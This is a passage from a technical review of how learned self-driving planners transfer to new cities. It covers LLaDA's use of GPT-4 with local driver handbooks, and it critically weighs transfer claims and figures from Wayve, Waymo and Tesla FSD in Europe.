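The Technical University of Munich trained the AutoE2E network from scratch on about 27,000 samples from its own research vehicle. The network's average error over three seconds was 0.43 m, compared with 0.96 m for a constant-velocity baseline. Good performance after local training may be all that matters to a company with plenty of local recordings.

Adaptation studies also need a planner retrained only on the local data for comparison. If it does as well as the fine-tuned one, the source data contributed nothing. Diehl and colleagues report no version of DTPP trained on the Singapore samples alone, and the Autoware group reports no version of AutoE2E trained on KITScenes alone. Their results therefore show how much the local data helped, but not whether starting from another city's planner was worthwhile.

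### Giving the planner the local traffic rules

A new city's traffic rules are already written down, so a planner might not have to infer them from recordings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, tried this with a system called LLaDA, which requires no further training. It works as follows:

1. A planner or a person describes the intended manoeuvre in words, such as "turn right" at a red light in New York.
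2. The language model GPT-4 receives this plan, the location and a description of anything unexpected, such as another driver honking. It picks one or two keywords.
3. A program finds the paragraphs with those keywords in the local driver's handbook.
4. GPT-4 rewrites the plan to comply with them. Here it would tell the car to wait, because New York City bans right turns on red.
5. The planner calculates a new path from the revised instructions.

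LLaDA should in principle address rule shift directly, since the handbook supplies the local rules, but its measured effect was tiny. When GPT-Driver, a planner based on a language model, was fine-tuned on nuScenes recordings from Singapore and tested in Boston, LLaDA reduced its average error from 0.63 to 0.62 m and its collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. The low error without LLaDA suggests that the planner rarely drove on the wrong side of the road in this test, so the handbook had little to correct.

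The researchers considered LLaDA too slow to control a car in closed loop, and it depends on accurate scene descriptions. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of region-specific driving knowledge, describes LLaDA's planning test as small and open-loop, and notes that the system was explicitly told its region. A car can get its region from satellite positioning, so this limitation matters less for deployment than for judging whether a model can recognise local rules from images.

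Later systems also look up local rules. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes one that searches regional databases of laws, manuals and past cases for rules relevant to the car's current situation. *DriveMCP* (2026) presents a driver-assistance system that searches by jurisdiction, matching both exact terms, such as a road sign's code, and text with a similar meaning. Its developers can add a new region's rules without retraining the system. If the search fails, the system gives the driver cautious advice based on the information it has.

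*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses language models to turn traffic laws into specific requirements for a given driving situation. A planner could check its candidate paths against these requirements without running a language model at every step.

Written rules cover only part of what changes between cities. A planner can get the rule to keep left in Singapore from a handbook, but not how closely local drivers follow each other or how to get past double-parked cars in Boston. It can learn these habits by fine-tuning on local recordings, but it may also learn to copy its own past motion.

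## Reports from self-driving cars entering new cities and countries

Several companies now run learned driving systems on public roads outside the countries where they first trained them. Most of their published figures are for systems that had already trained on local recordings and usually ran with a person at the wheel ready to take over.

### Wayve in the United States and Germany

Wayve, a London company, trains one network to drive in all its markets without detailed maps. It expanded into the United States in October 2024, which meant switching from left-hand to right-hand traffic as well as driving on new streets. In March 2025 it published results as multiples of a starting level that it did not disclose. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* gives these figures:

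| Move | New local or vehicle data | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|
| Britain → United States | None | Starting level |
| Britain → United States | 100 hours | 5 times the starting level |
| Britain → United States | 500 hours | 40 times the starting level |
| Britain and United States → Germany | None | 3 times the American starting level |
| To a new type of vehicle | 100 hours | 8 times the level before the new data |

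The first American test and the German test were zero-shot. Wayve collected the 500 hours of American recordings over eight weeks. EV Magazine describes the result as comparable to performance in Britain, while *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* (James, 2025) describes it only as "approaching" that level. Neither article names the metric or says whether a safety driver was in the car.

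Suppose the car at first drove 1 km between takeovers by a safety driver in the United States. It would then have driven 40 km between takeovers there after training on 500 hours of local data, but only 3 km on arrival in Germany. If the multiples all use the same scale, the system performed far worse in Germany before training on any German data than it did in the United States after local training.

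Wayve attributes the better start in Germany to more diverse training data. But much of the improvement could come from the network's earlier training in the United States, where people drive on the right, as they do in Germany.

In a separate comparison, networks trained on a mix of British and American data had lower prediction errors in every region, including Germany, which was not in their training data. Most pooling studies don't test on a third dataset. It is unclear from either account whether the networks trained on equal amounts of data. A lower prediction error also doesn't guarantee better driving.

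The eightfold gain on a new vehicle is also hard to interpret, because without the score on the old vehicle, readers can't tell how much performance fell when the vehicle changed or how much of that loss the 100 hours recovered. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, says it designed its system to adapt automatically to vehicles with different sensors and controls.

### Wayve in Japan and on tour

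UKTN (2025) reports that Wayve's system completed its first drives in Japan, where traffic keeps left as in Britain, on the day it arrived. EVMagz calls these zero-shot drives successful but gives no score for them. Within a month, performance on an internal metric had doubled with what the company describes as 1% local data. The amount of local data is unclear without the total, since 1% could be 100 hours out of 10,000 or 10,000 hours out of a million.

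Within three months, Wayve had trained a new version on data that was 2% Japanese. The company reports that the largest gains were in Japan, at up to 275%, while Britain gained up to 150%, Germany 190% and the United States 210%. Because performance also rose so much in Britain, where the system had already been trained on local data, general improvements to the network may account for much of the Japanese gain.

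Wayve also drove with a single network across Europe, North America and Asia without retraining it along the way. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) covers the first 90 cities and more than 10,000 hours of driving, all with human supervision. The company had no earlier data from 14% of the cities (about 13), and only sparse data from carmakers or other partners for another 47%. The post doesn't report how often the supervisors intervened, so it doesn't show how well the car drove.

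By February 2026, Wayve's tour had covered more than 500 cities. An announcement published by the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan calls this driving "zero-shot", meaning Wayve did not fine-tune the network for each city. This is looser than the research definition because it allows training data from the test cities. Wayve's training data came from more than 70 countries and may have included many of the cities on the tour.

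In September 2026, Wayve and Uber began offering rides to the public anywhere in London except the airports (Wayve, 2026). A licensed driver stays at the wheel. Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026). London is Wayve's home city, so the service is evidence of how well the system works after long local training, not of how well it transfers to new cities.

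### Waymo's preparation of new cities

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Before opening in a new city, it maps the streets in detail and tests its cars with trained specialists in the driver's seat. It compares the system's driving there with its driving in cities where Waymo already operates, and refines the system where local conditions differ. The company says the system's basic driving ability carries over.

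Waymo does not appear to have published a figure that would test this claim, such as its system's performance in a new city before local work or the hours of local data the system needed. Its public crash statistics compare its cars with human drivers in the same areas. These statistics cover driving without a safety driver, so they are stronger evidence of safety than Wayve's multiples, but they describe performance after Waymo has prepared the city.

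### Tesla's evidence from Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses eight cameras and a neural network that learns largely by imitating human driving. It is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026, and by October seven other EU countries had followed.

None of the European figures measures zero-shot transfer. Tesla says in *Article 39*, its submission to regulators, that trained operators drove manually in Europe to collect training data. The RDW says the European software is not comparable with the American version, so American results can't serve as a baseline for the European ones.

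The table combines Tesla's figures with those in RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

| Evidence | Amount | Person at the wheel | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's test fleet in eight countries | About 1.6 million km | Tesla's test drivers | No collisions that Tesla attributes to FSD |
| Fixed routes in six cities | Over 230,000 scenario tests | Tesla's test drivers | More than 99% passed |
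| RDW's own tests | Over 1,000 runs | Not stated | Met the requirements; no score given |
| Dutch customers, to mid-2026 | About 24 million km | Car owners | No "relevant incidents" |

Tesla's collision-free test driving is weaker evidence than it seems. In Europe, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had about 0.3 major and 0.9 minor collisions per million miles (1.6 million km). At those rates, ordinary drivers would often cover the same distance without a collision. The test drivers could also intervene before a mistake became a crash.

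The Dutch customers drove much farther. At the same average rates, they would have had about four major and thirteen minor collisions. But RDW doesn't define a "relevant" incident, so its statement could mean that there were no crashes or only that none was FSD's fault.

On the fixed routes, each test covered one encounter with a road feature, such as a crossing or traffic light. FSD passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests. Tesla says none of the about 77 failures were safety-critical. At a 99% pass rate, a trip with 50 such encounters would have a 39% chance of at least one failure, if failures were independent.

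Tesla also compares FSD's collision rate in North America with that of manual driving in Europe. This assumes that FSD would have the same rate on European roads, which is what a transfer test should establish. Even with that assumption, the two rates of major collisions on highways are almost identical, at 0.118 and 0.117 per million miles.

Seven traffic-safety researchers criticised Tesla's European study in a Reuters investigation, carried in Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). They objected that Tesla compared its own professional drivers using FSD with ordinary owners driving manually, and that the FSD sample was too small to establish crash rates. Tesla instead used measures such as horn use and hard braking, whose relation to crashes is uncertain. Its later evidence also includes collision data from about 70,000 FSD users in five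 European countries, according to EVWire. Collision data are a better basis for measuring safety, though owners still choose when to switch the system on.

### Problems with local rules

Landauro (2026) reported that Flanders planned about 5,000 km of its own FSD tests to look for differences from Dutch roads and traffic rules. Flanders later approved FSD. In July 2026, Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested FSD for three days over about 400 km.

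*Tesla FSD épinglé par un test belge* (Tessier, 2026) reports that FSD exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h sections. A Chinese account of the test, 凤凰网's *特斯拉FSD在欧洲引发质疑* (2026), gives an average speed of 44 km/h. The car's screen showed that it had recognised 30 km/h signs, but often displayed a limit of 50 km/h. FSD also tried to overtake cyclists where passing them is illegal. The group praised its caution around pedestrians and cyclists, which suggests that some driving skills transferred better than knowledge of local rules.

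Tesla may have intended some of the speeding. It had asked regulators to let FSD exceed the detected limit to match surrounding traffic, and its European software allowed FSD to exceed the limit by up to 50%. In a 30 km/h zone, that permitted 45 km/h, just above the average speed in the Belgian test. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November 2026 RDW approved cutting the margin to 10%.

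The lower margin doesn't solve misread limits. Where the limit is 30 km/h, FSD could now drive at up to 33 km/h, but if it misread the limit as 50, it could still drive at 55.

Individual drives elsewhere have revealed other problems. Some narrow Dutch roads have a dotted line near each edge instead of a centre line, and drivers cross these lines to pass each other. In a video described by CleanTechnica (2026), a Tesla tended to stay between the lines, which nearly forced oncoming cars off the road. In Australia, a researcher at the University of Queensland (2026) spent 100 days with FSD and found that it had trouble with speed limits that apply only at certain times, such as those near schools.

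China has similar time-dependent rules. In January 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that bus lanes open to cars only at certain hours were among the biggest difficulties there. He said Tesla had trained on publicly available videos of Chinese streets because it could not take its own recordings out of the country. Tesla's European submission lists China as a market, but its collision comparisons cover only North America and Europe, so they give no before-and-after figure for the move to China.

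These reports document real mistakes but can't show how often they happen. The roads may have been chosen for their difficulty, and Tesla may have changed the software since. EU countries could vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December 2026, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

### Why these figures are not comparable with benchmark scores

On a benchmark, all planners are tested on the same scenes and scored with a public formula. Neither is true of Wayve's internal metric, and because Wayve reports improvements as multiples, readers can't tell the absolute level of performance. A fortyfold improvement could mean going from one takeover every 100 metres to one every 4 km, or from one every 10 km to one every 400 km.

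Companies also choose their routes. A car that repeats fixed routes passes through the same junctions many times, and its developers can correct the faults they find there. Tesla's customers choose when to use FSD, and may switch it off in heavy rain or at awkward junctions. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons don't control for weather, traffic density or the difficulty of the situation.

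Local maps can also supply speed limits and turn bans that the planner would otherwise have to learn. Good driving in a newly mapped city therefore shows that the whole system works there, but not how much of its success comes from the planner.

A zero-shot benchmark tests a fixed network, but a company entering a new city or country can use its cars' mistakes there to train the next version. Performance figures from the start and end of an expansion may therefore come from different networks.

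When a safety driver corrects the car, the planner resumes from a familiar position, so its errors don't compound. The number of interventions also depends on how cautious the driver is. Companies can leave bad days out of their reports, whereas the researchers in Kashiwa reported the run in which their vehicle stopped after 72 metres.

### What real roads add

These reports provide evidence that simulations cannot. On a Dutch street, unlike in nuPlan, human drivers react to the car, and the planner has to work with that car's cameras, brakes and steering. The 24 million km driven by Dutch customers show that a learned system can be usable in a new country after local data collection, testing and software changes, as long as drivers supervise it.

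Wayve's American results suggest that this local work can be modest. The company collected its 500 hours of recordings, less than half of nuPlan's 1,282, in two months. But it had already trained the network on a large amount of British driving. A planner that starts with a few hours of recordings from one city, as in many academic tests, may need far more local data to perform as well.
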